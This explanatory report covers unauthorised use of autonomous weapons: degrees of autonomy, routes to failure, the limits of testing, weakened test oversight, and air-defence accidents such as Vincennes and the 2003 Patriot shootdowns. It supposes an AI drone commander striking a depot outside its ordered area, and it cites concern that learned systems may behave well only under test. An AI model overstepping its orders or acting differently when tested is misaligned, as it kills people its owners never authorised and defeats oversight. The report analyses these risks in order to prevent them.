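# Autonomous weapons and unauthorised use: how armed systems could act without their owner's authority

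## What autonomous weapons are and how their owner's authority can fail

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used guns of this kind since around 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and armies now want the same ability in cheap drones, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Much of the public debate is about whether such weapons can comply with the law of war, and whether machines should decide to kill at all. Another problem is keeping the weapon under the command of its owner, normally a state whose officers decide when to use it. The more the weapon does by itself, the fewer chances those officers have to refuse. Unauthorised use means any use of force by a weapon that its legitimate owner did not authorise. The cause may be a software fault, an enemy who has broken into the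 control link, an officer acting alone, or an AI system that goes further than its orders.

### Degrees of autonomy

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the same lack of agreement around the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The most cited official definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons mainly by what the human operator does rather than by how sophisticated the machine is.

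A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With the American AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, the pilot picks an aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar guides it over the last stretch. Under the directive, the person must choose something fairly specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that, as far as possible, only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an empty area in the hope that a target would appear, the missile would in effect be an autonomous weapon, even with no change to its hardware.

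A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, works this way in its automatic mode because anti-ship missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each burst. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a radar transmission and then dives at the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of radar but not the individual radar, and nobody approves the final dive. Military writers describe a human as "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can only watch and stop it, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. The US Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they choose their own targets.

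Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the test. Scharre wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that they "generally do not exist", and ten years later the Congressional Research Service still described them as not yet in widespread development. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out the rest, including the route, navigation without GPS, the target and the method of attack. They judge that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. The Harpy, in service since the 1990s, counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive's test but not under theirs.

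The degree of human control matters for safety mainly because it determines how long a failure can continue. Scharre describes control as the ability to predict what a system will do in the place where it operates, and to correct it when it does something else. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for a person before each new target. A supervised weapon can continue to malfunction until its crew notices the fault, understands it and gets a command through. An unsupervised weapon can't be corrected until it has finished. Scharre calls the harm a system could do before it is corrected its damage potential. Suppose a faulty launcher fires one missile every five seconds and its crew needs thirty seconds to shut it down. It will fire about six missiles in that time. If nobody is watching, it could fire every missile on board.

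### What makes a use of force authorised

The legitimate owner of a weapon is the state or armed force entitled to command it, acting through its lawful chain of command. Possessing or building a weapon does not confer that entitlement. A militia that steals a launcher, for example, can fire it but has no right to. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

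The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. The links are individuals, so a program that relays or generates an order is not itself a source of authority. The objective must also be lawful, so a superior's approval does not make an order to commit a crime valid. States can redraw the chain, as the United States is doing now. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command for such weapons to begin operating by October 2027.

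Rules of engagement come next. They tell forces in what circumstances, and against whom, they may open fire. Each mission then adds limits on target, place and time. A rifleman can remember these rules and limits, but for an autonomous weapon somebody has to turn them into settings, such as a list of target signatures, a boundary on a map and a time to stop. The US directive requires, among other things, that a weapon keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Mission limits are separate from the weapon's operating limits, which are the places, times, targets and conditions for which it has been approved at all. A strike can therefore be within the operating limits and still breach the mission's orders.

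The closest official American term for such a failure is "unintended engagement". The Department of Defense defines it, for US military operations, as the use of force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 edition of the directive, as excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, referred to force "resulting in damage" that "human operators" did not intend. The newer wording seems to also cover force that causes no damage, such as a missile that misses a friendly aircraft. The wording may change again, because the White House memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

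Unauthorised use overlaps with the American term "unintended engagement" but is a wider idea. It depends on whether the owner gave permission, while the American term depends on what commanders or operators meant to hit. If an operator deliberately fires on a target that no superior approved, the owner never authorised the attack, but it fits the American definition badly because the operator intended it. The definition also fits badly when a militia uses a stolen weapon, because that is not part of a US military operation.

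### Four routes to unauthorised use

The simplest way for an autonomous weapon to act without its owner's authority is for a part to fail or the software to misidentify an object. For example, a coastal battery's software might classify a friendly jet, returning low and fast from a mission, as an incoming missile. The battery could then fire before the crew has finished comparing the jet's track with the day's flight plans.

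An outsider may take over the weapon, gaining command of it without the owner's consent, or spoof it by feeding it false signals that it accepts as real. Jamming, by contrast, only blocks signals. For example, an enemy could broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that make a loitering munition compute a position inside its approved area when it is actually over a neighbouring country. If it detected a radar there that matched its target list, it would dive to attack it.

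An insider can misuse autonomous weapons without any technical trick, because they already have access. For example, a captain with valid codes could mark a rival unit's barracks as an approved target area. The drones would check the codes, accept them, and attack.

Lastly, a system may go beyond its instructions in pursuing its task, even if no part is broken and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a commander orders an AI system in charge of a group of drones to keep an enemy runway closed until morning and to strike nothing outside the airfield. The system predicts that repair crews will come from a depot in a nearby town, and sends two drones to destroy the depot. This differs from misidentification, because the system has recognised the depot correctly. It also differs from a badly drafted order, in which the commander forgets to mention the airfield boundary. In that case the system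 would have stayed within its instructions, and the mistake would be the commander's. Scharre, writing in 2016, was mostly concerned with rigid programs that cannot depart from their instructions when common sense demands it. In a footnote, he warned that systems able to weigh the wider context could bring more serious problems.

Takeover and insider misuse involve someone acting against the owner's will, whatever their motive, while malfunction and overreach do not. This difference affects how much reassurance a good safety record can provide. An owner can try to measure how often a random fault occurs, but an adversary looks for an input that causes the error and supplies it on purpose, at the worst moment, as often as it works. A misidentification that would be very rare by accident can therefore become routine once an enemy has learned how to provoke it.

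The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" covers both accidents and hostile interference. It lists coding errors, human error and malfunctions alongside cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing and decoys. The list does not mention deliberate misuse by an insider or a system that exceeds its instructions, though it is open-ended, and the department elsewhere tells testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The department takes minimising failure to mean reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

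### One engagement through a network

Few modern weapons find, identify and attack a target using only their own equipment. Most belong to a system-of-systems, a network of separately built and managed systems that act together. Air defence is the clearest example, and a single engagement runs roughly as follows.

A radar sends out pulses and picks up an echo from a low, fast object. It computes the object's position, speed and heading from several echoes in a row, and together these make a track. The track does not identify the object. A data link, such as the Link 16 radio network that NATO forces share, carries the track as a short digital message to a command post and to other units. They must all agree on the time and on their own positions for the message to mean the same thing everywhere. If data from two radars differ slightly, one aircraft can appear on the screen as two.

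To identify the aircraft, an interrogator next sends a coded radio signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be hostile, or its transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's code. The command software considers the missing reply alongside flight corridors, speed and other reports, then labels the track friendly, unknown or hostile. For a hostile track, it picks a battery within range. The crew must then approve the shot if the system is semi-autonomous, or has a few seconds to forbid it if the system is supervised. If the shot goes ahead, the launcher fires an interceptor, which is guided by its own seeker near the end of its flight.

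If the aircraft was friendly, the system attacked the wrong target even though every component met its specification. The radar reported a real echo, the link delivered the message on time, the interrogator correctly recorded no reply, and the interceptor hit the object it was sent to hit. The error was the assumption that an aircraft that does not reply is hostile. That assumption was not part of any single component, so no manufacturer's contract covered it.

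Different firms usually make the radar, the link terminals, the command software and the launcher, and the transponder may belong to another service or an ally. American drone networks are divided in the same way. The Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps each have a separate programme for connecting sensors to weapons, as CSIS describes. The Army has given prototype contracts to two firms, each leading its own industry team. Drone makers add command software that works only with their own aircraft, and in May 2026 the Army held a sprint at Fort Carson to get such systems to exchange data. Ukraine's network, Delta, is far more unified, but it also grew piece by piece, from a digital map that volunteers drew up in 2016. It now takes in commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and no single organisation designed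 all of these inputs.

CSIS's evidence is about who builds these networks, and there is less direct evidence about who tests them. The US directive makes each military department responsible for testing its own weapons and has a central office approve test plans for major programmes. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a reconnaissance drone that supplies the target track for someone else's missile. A joint exercise can connect everything for a week, but it tests only that week's configuration, and the next software update or visiting ally changes the network slightly.

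The network also makes it less clear which part is the weapon. In the engagement above, the command software made the choices, not the launcher. Bondar and Mande therefore want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that selects targets and directs force, even if it runs on a server far from the explosive. Their reading fits the directive's test, which concerns selecting and engaging targets. It is also broad, since it would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and in a network like Delta that might be a great deal of software.

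### Why a weapon can work as built and still lack authority

A weapon usually cannot sense the facts its authority depends on: who gave the order, whether they were entitled to, and whether the order still stands. It holds only stand-ins for those facts, such as a code, a map boundary, a clock and a target signature. A weapon that works properly stays within its authority while the stand-ins match the facts, but when they don't match, it can exceed that authority without malfunctioning. Like the captain's drones, a munition that takes off ten minutes before a ceasefire, out of radio contact, will be working as designed when it strikes its target half an hour later.

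Scharre compares the problem to a working alarm clock that its owner has set to p.m. instead of a.m. Better engineering will therefore reduce malfunctions but do little about an order that has lapsed or a code held by the wrong person. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A weapon can be reliable without being controllable. People also exceed their authority in war, and Scharre grants that human soldiers make fatal mistakes and commit atrocities, but he argues that a person who must approve each attack can also stop a wrong one.

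### Kinds of evidence

No public body counts unauthorised uses of force by autonomous weapons, so the danger has to be judged from several kinds of evidence, some weaker than others. Statistical methods can establish how many trials it would take to rule out a given failure rate, but not the actual rate. Accident investigations establish that a failure happened and in what order things went wrong, but they mostly cover older air-defence systems and rarely include a count of the times the same system worked. Reports from combat and trials are more current, though many come from armies and manufacturers with an interest in promoting their weapons or hiding problems. Security researchers can prove that a break-in is possible on the equipment they tested, but not that an enemy could do it in the field. For systems that exceed their instructions, the main evidence is experiments on AI models,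 few of which had any connection to a weapon. Researchers can use wargames and simulations to trace how a single failure might spread through a fleet or between two states, but the results depend on the designers' assumptions.

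## Why testing cannot cover every input and output

Testers give a weapon a set of inputs, such as radar echoes, camera images, radio messages and the time of day. They check its output, which might be a label on a screen, a change of course or a command to fire. Each test shows how the weapon responds to one set of inputs. If testers could try every set, they could list every situation in which the weapon would fire and compare that list with what its owner had authorised. Any modern weapon has far too many possible sets of inputs to test them all, so testers try a sample and infer how the weapon would respond to the rest.

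### Counting the combinations

Suppose the decision to fire depends on fifty yes/no inputs, such as whether an aircraft's transponder replied and whether the aircraft is inside a flight corridor. Each input doubles the number of combinations, so fifty inputs give 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer running 1,000 tests a second would need about 36,000 years to test them all. Even a picture of eight by eight dots, each black or white, contains 64 yes/no inputs, and a drone's camera produces far larger pictures many times a second.

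Networks also raise the count, because each linked unit can be in several states. A radar can be searching, tracking, overheating or restarting, and launchers and data links have states of their own. Ten linked units with 20 states each have 20^10 joint states, or about 10^13, which would take the same computer more than 300 years to test. That figure leaves out the order and timing of messages. Ten messages can arrive in about 3.6 million different orders, and a half-second delay in one of them may make a single aircraft appear on the screen as two. In 2015 the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded, in a passage that Scharre quotes, that autonomous software has "too many possible states and combination of states" for anyone to test each one.

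Many combinations of inputs never occur, and others make no difference. An aircraft can't be parked and flying at once, and an air-defence battery's software should treat an aircraft at 3,000 metres the same way as one at 3,001. Testers therefore sort inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and try a few from each. This sorting can fail because testers have to guess which differences matter to the program. For example, if the program applies a different rule above 3,000 metres, those two aircraft belong in different groups.

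### How many clean trials a claim needs

A sample can still give an upper bound on a weapon's failure rate. If trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. It is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. They need about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Nobody test-fires that many missiles. An army that launches twenty interceptors without a failure has ruled out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but twenty launches are too few to show it.

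An error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large fleet. If 1,000 drones each classify 100 objects a day, the fleet makes ten mistakes a day at that rate.

The formula also holds only if testers draw the trials from the same mix of conditions that the weapon will meet in use, and if no trial simply repeats another. If testers flew a drone past the same tank on the same clear morning 30,000 times, they would learn very little about how the drone responds to tanks in fog.

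### Ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit decades ago, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability that designers of life-critical systems wanted. Their example was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that receives K inputs an hour for t hours, with a probability p of failing on each, fails at some point with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). At ten inputs a second, the program receives 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so p has to be below about 3 in a quadrillion to meet the target.

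If a system failed on average once every ten billion hours, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give them a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then examined the shortcuts that engineers had proposed. One was to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and use it to predict the rate after the next repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six stages of repair. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Nobody could know whether the curve would still be accurate at such low failure rates.

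Another shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli discuss, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A designer who requires a weapon's radar software and camera software to agree before it fires relies on the same assumption of independence. Requiring agreement may well reduce mistakes, but if the same conditions cause errors in both programs, multiplying their error rates will overstate the reduction.

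A weapon arguably does not need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. Butler and Finelli accept that tests can measure low and moderate reliability, by which they mean failure rates higher than one in ten million hours. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, by Littlewood, similarly finds that the levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Whether a modest level is enough depends on how much damage the weapon could do. An owner might accept a failure rate for one supervised gun but not for thousands of unsupervised drones running the same software.

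### Errors in large programs

Direct evidence also shows that large programs contain errors when they enter service. Scharre, drawing on a 2004 programming handbook, gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. Twenty million lines would contain 300,000 to 1 million errors at the average rate, and 2,000 to 10,000 at the lower rate.

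These totals are estimates from error rates more than twenty years old, and nobody counted the actual errors in the aircraft. Many errors are harmless, such as a misplaced label on a maintenance screen, so the totals are a poor guide to how often a weapon would misfire. But they make it hard to believe that a program of this size has no serious errors left. Although NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, that code had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the labour this took unworkable for programs of many millions of lines.

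An error can stay hidden for years if nobody supplies the input that triggers it. When F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, eight of them crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre takes the story from a February 2007 CNN interview with Don Sheppard, a retired Air Force major general, which is weaker evidence than an accident investigation. If Sheppard's account is right, every pilot and programmer knew that the date line existed, but the testers had not found out how the software would behave when an aircraft crossed it.

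The eight aircraft also failed together because every copy of their software had the same defect, so flying eight aircraft instead of one gave no protection. Thousands more flight hours on one side of the line would have lowered the 3/n bound without revealing the defect.

### Updates and new surroundings

A test result applies to the version that testers tried. When programmers change the software, they may introduce a new error or expose an old one that other code had been masking. Testers can repeat the trials or argue that the change did not affect anything important. An army that updates its drones every week would need another 30,000 clean trials each week to support the claim of 1 in 10,000 on test evidence alone. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for regression testing after changes, which means running earlier tests again on the new version. This is a good way to catch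 damage to functions that used to work, but is less likely to catch an error that only new inputs would trigger.

A weapon can also become less reliable without any change to its software. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms, so that a system trained on the old ones classifies soldiers less accurately. Engineers call this data drift. It is probably worse in war than in most civilian uses, because armies camouflage their vehicles, damage roads and buildings, and copy each other's equipment.

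In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) turned concerns from hundreds of documents into a checklist of 565 questions for buyers and commanders. One group of questions is about whether tests represented the breadth and complexity of the place where the system will operate. Another is about whether a mission is so long, or covers so large an area, that the earlier assessment no longer holds. A drone tested for two hours over a desert range may meet dusk, rain and a town if it stays up for two days. The checklist could help a commander notice that the tests didn't cover those conditions, but it can't show how the drone would behave in them.

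### Learned components

In a conventional program, testers can compare what the software does with a written specification. Butler and Finelli say that software is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A neural network that recognises vehicles has no such specification, because nobody writes down which arrangements of pixels are a tank. Instead, its developers show it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network's labels mostly match theirs. Testers can check the network's labels for individual pictures against human judgement, but they can't find its errors by reading the program.

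Developers usually test such a network on pictures held back from training. They commonly split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other, as Colijn and Podar describe. The test pictures are new to the network but come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training pictures. A score of 99 per cent is good evidence that the network will do well on similar pictures, but much weaker evidence that it will recognise a snow-covered tank if the collection came from a desert.

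Networks can also fail on inputs that a human tester wouldn't think to try. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which generally accurate image classifiers identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the study is a poor guide to how often current networks would make this mistake. It is still relevant to choosing test cases, because testers can group inputs sensibly only if they know roughly which ones the network treats as similar. It is also a reason not to rely on a network's own confidence as a safety check.

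Colijn and Podar add that a learned system might behave well during tests and differently in use. If that happened in a weapon, the 3/n bound would no longer apply, because the trials would not sample the behaviour that testers wanted to measure. They support this with hypothetical scenarios rather than experiments on weapons.

### Inputs chosen by an enemy

The 3/n bound assumes failures happen by chance, but an enemy can cause them on purpose. Even if only one of the 2^50 combinations made a weapon fire on its own side, an enemy who discovered that combination could supply it every day.

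An enemy with a captured copy of the weapon can search methodically for a combination of inputs that causes an error. Its engineers can try an input, see how the output changes, and use the result to choose the next one. They don't need access to the code if they can predict the weapon's behaviour, which is why Scharre lists exploiting predictable behaviour alongside hacking and false signals. For example, if a drone always turns towards the strongest radar signal, an enemy can place a transmitter wherever it wants the drone to go.

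Owners can hire people to attack their own weapons in the same way, and this finds errors that random trials would miss. But a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the weapon may be secure or the attackers may have had too little time or imagination. Owners also can't use failed attacks to calculate a limit like 3/n on the chance that the next attack succeeds, because nobody knows how the next attacker's choices will compare with the last one's.

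### What other methods can prove

**Combinatorial testing** covers many interactions with few tests. Fifty yes/no inputs have 4,900 possible pairs of settings, and nine tests can be chosen to include every pair. If a fault appears whenever two particular settings occur together, these nine tests will trigger it. The number of tests stays small only if faults depend on a few conditions at once. A battery might fire on a friendly jet only if the jet is low, fast, outside its corridor, not answering the interrogator and shown twice on the screen. Five yes/no inputs have 32 combinations, and nine tests can include at most nine of them. Testers can cover larger groups of settings with more tests, but they will still miss any input they leave off their list, such as the date line.

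Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. At one run a second, a computer can simulate 30,000 engagements in less than nine hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that rapid testing could even reach their strictest target for a system that makes very few decisions. At a tenth of a second per test, it would take about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and 16 months for one that receives one a day. Even if a weapon rarely decides to fire, the software that tracks objects and feeds that decision runs continuously. Testers also have to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

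Simulation measures the failure rate in the simulated world. To apply that rate to a battlefield, engineers have to assume that they have modelled the sensors, weather, radio links and people well enough. They can check the model against field trials, including the failed drone trials described in a later section. Good agreement justifies some confidence in the model under similar conditions, but it does not establish that the model is right about conditions that nobody has tried in the field.

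**Formal verification** replaces sampling with mathematical proof. Engineers state a property in exact terms, such as "the program never sends a fire command when the computed position is outside the boundary", and prove that the code satisfies it. The proof covers every input, including any that an enemy might choose, so engineers don't need the 36,000 years of tests for that property. Of the methods described here, only formal verification can prove that something never happens, provided its assumptions hold.

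Those assumptions concern the link between the program and the world. The proof in the example is about the position the program computes, so if an enemy spoofs the navigation signal, the program can follow the proven rule while the weapon is over another country. Engineers must also have modelled the hardware correctly and chosen the right properties to prove. Choosing them is hard for learned components, because nobody can write an exact definition of how a hospital looks from the air. Engineers can still prove narrower claims, such as that a slight change in brightness will not alter the label on a particular picture.

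Butler and Finelli warned that, at the highest levels of reliability, no experiment could determine whether formal verification works better than building redundant versions. Engineers would have to choose between them by extrapolation or argument. The argument for formal verification is strong for rules such as a boundary or a time limit, because they are short and exact.

**Run-time monitoring** gets more information out of each trial. While a test runs, testers record what happens inside the system and check it against a set of rules. For example, a monitor could log every moment at which the software labels a friendly aircraft hostile, even if the label changes back before anything fires. A thousand trials with no wrong shots but forty such moments would be much more worrying than a thousand trials with no wrong shots and no such moments. The method shows only whether the system broke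 the listed rules in those trials. It also needs an independent record of what actually happened, because a monitor that uses the same faulty radar data as the weapon may repeat the weapon's mistake. Engineers can leave monitors in place after the trials as a safeguard, to stop a weapon that breaks a rule.

Narrow operating limits reduce what testers have to cover. If designers can fix thirty of the fifty inputs, for instance by limiting the weapon to use at sea, in daylight and against fast incoming missiles, the remaining twenty have about a million combinations, which the computer from the first example would test in under eighteen minutes. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks prepared for a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) argues that such weapons can be "highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviours", and cites the shipboard guns that shoot down missiles. Conroy blames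 poor reliability on how people develop, test and limit the systems, rather than on autonomy itself.

This is probably the best way to deal with the number of possible inputs, and it works well with formal verification. Engineers can prove that the software will not fire outside a computed boundary, then concentrate their trials on what happens inside it. But the limits have to hold in practice, and a friendly aircraft may fly through an area that planners had declared empty, as the accidents with automated air defences discussed later will show. Commanders also want weapons for chaotic places, such as towns and contested front lines, where fixing thirty inputs would rule out most uses of the weapon.

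### Who does the testing

All these methods require skilled people, test ranges and time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes how the 2012 version of the US directive required rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic operational tests. The directive did not specify a minimum number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 guidance, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, calls for demonstrably reliable systems and for reviews of their reliability as they learn or move into new settings. In 2023, the US National Academies studied the Air Force's ability to test AI-enabled systems and urged it to appoint a senior champion for such testing.

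In the United States, the main independent check on weapons testing is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an automated anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's immediate reorganisation in a memorandum dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, saying that some of its functions were redundant and not required by law. He estimated savings of $300 million a year.

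The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, reports that the authorised number fell to 30 in June 2025 and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some came off the list for ordinary reasons, because they had finished testing, merged or ended, but the office also decided that others no longer needed oversight.

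Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and that the cuts closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Staff reported a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The cyber unit, however, was back to nine of its former ten posts by January 2026.

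GAO identified a risk and did not single out autonomous weapons. Military Times notes that the auditors confirmed no case of a defective weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office continued to ensure adequate testing. In November 2025, Hegseth gave a reason for accepting less scrutiny: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops can die while they wait for a weapon, but the trade is harder to defend for an autonomous weapon with a fault shared across copies, because rapid fielding puts more faulty copies into use before anyone finds the fault.

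Better methods could recover some of the lost capacity, but the department has been slow to require them. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's test policies did not fully reflect practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers update to match a real system. The gaps were largest in the policies for major weapons and for the fast-track route.

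Outsiders also now have less information about weapons testing. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them. The department called the removal an operational security measure in a statement quoted by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has posted copies of the reports. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying Bloomberg, says the concern is that rival states could use AI to search 25 years of reports for weaknesses in American weapons.

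That concern has some merit, since a list of known faults would help an enemy choose inputs that trigger them. But the reports were unclassified, and the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version. Without these reports, researchers outside the government will find it harder to learn what testers tried and which faults they found.

Congress has considered changing who tests autonomous weapons. A 2027 defence proposal from the House Armed Services Committee would authorise regional test hubs and create a central register of test facilities, including university and commercial ones. In the Senate, a bill summarised by PolicyRisk would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. That could bring together expertise that DOT&E has lost. But if that commander also had to get the weapons into service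 quickly, this would weaken the separation between tester and user that Congress wanted in 1983.

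## Accidents with automated air defences

Air-defence crews have worked with automated weapons for longer than almost anyone else. Investigators have examined several of their accidents closely, and the reports are the best public record of how such weapons hit the wrong target in the field. In most of these accidents, someone could have stopped the shot but didn't, so the reports deal with the crews' actions as much as the software.

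### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats had attacked merchant ships. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It could track and classify aircraft, choose a weapon for each target and run the firing sequence, but that morning the crew made the decisions. Radar operators mistook an aircraft approaching from Iran for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after it appeared on their screens, the captain decided to fire, and the ship launched two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. The United States later compensated their families.

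In the Fogarty report, the official inquiry, Navy investigators concluded that Aegis had supplied the correct altitude. The airliner was climbing, but the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) discusses two ways this could have happened.

One explanation involves the track numbers Aegis uses to label every object on the screen. The Vincennes had the airliner as number 4474, while the USS Sides, a ship working with it, had entered it as 4131. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically moved the airliner to 4131 and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received the altitude of the landing aircraft, which really was descending. Aegis did not alert them that it had reassigned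 the number.

The crew may instead have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on scratch pads, during combat.

The Navy and Congress put much of the blame on "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack ignore or misread evidence against it. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations may be right, since a crew that expected an attack had little reason to double-check a report that the aircraft was diving at them.

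A warship's captain may fire in self-defence without asking a superior, so in one sense the chain of command had authorised the shot, though it had never authorised an attack on an airliner. The American term "unintended engagement" fits this case well, because a person entitled to fire did so on false information.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

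In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot air defence system, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly and enemy aircraft share the sky and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War to engage Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war complacent, and his warnings in 1992 had no effect.

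On 23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the British inquiry that Ding cites. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt.

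After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any missile launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

About a week later, Patriot radars operating close together interfered with one another and produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted the launchers prepared in case they were needed, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

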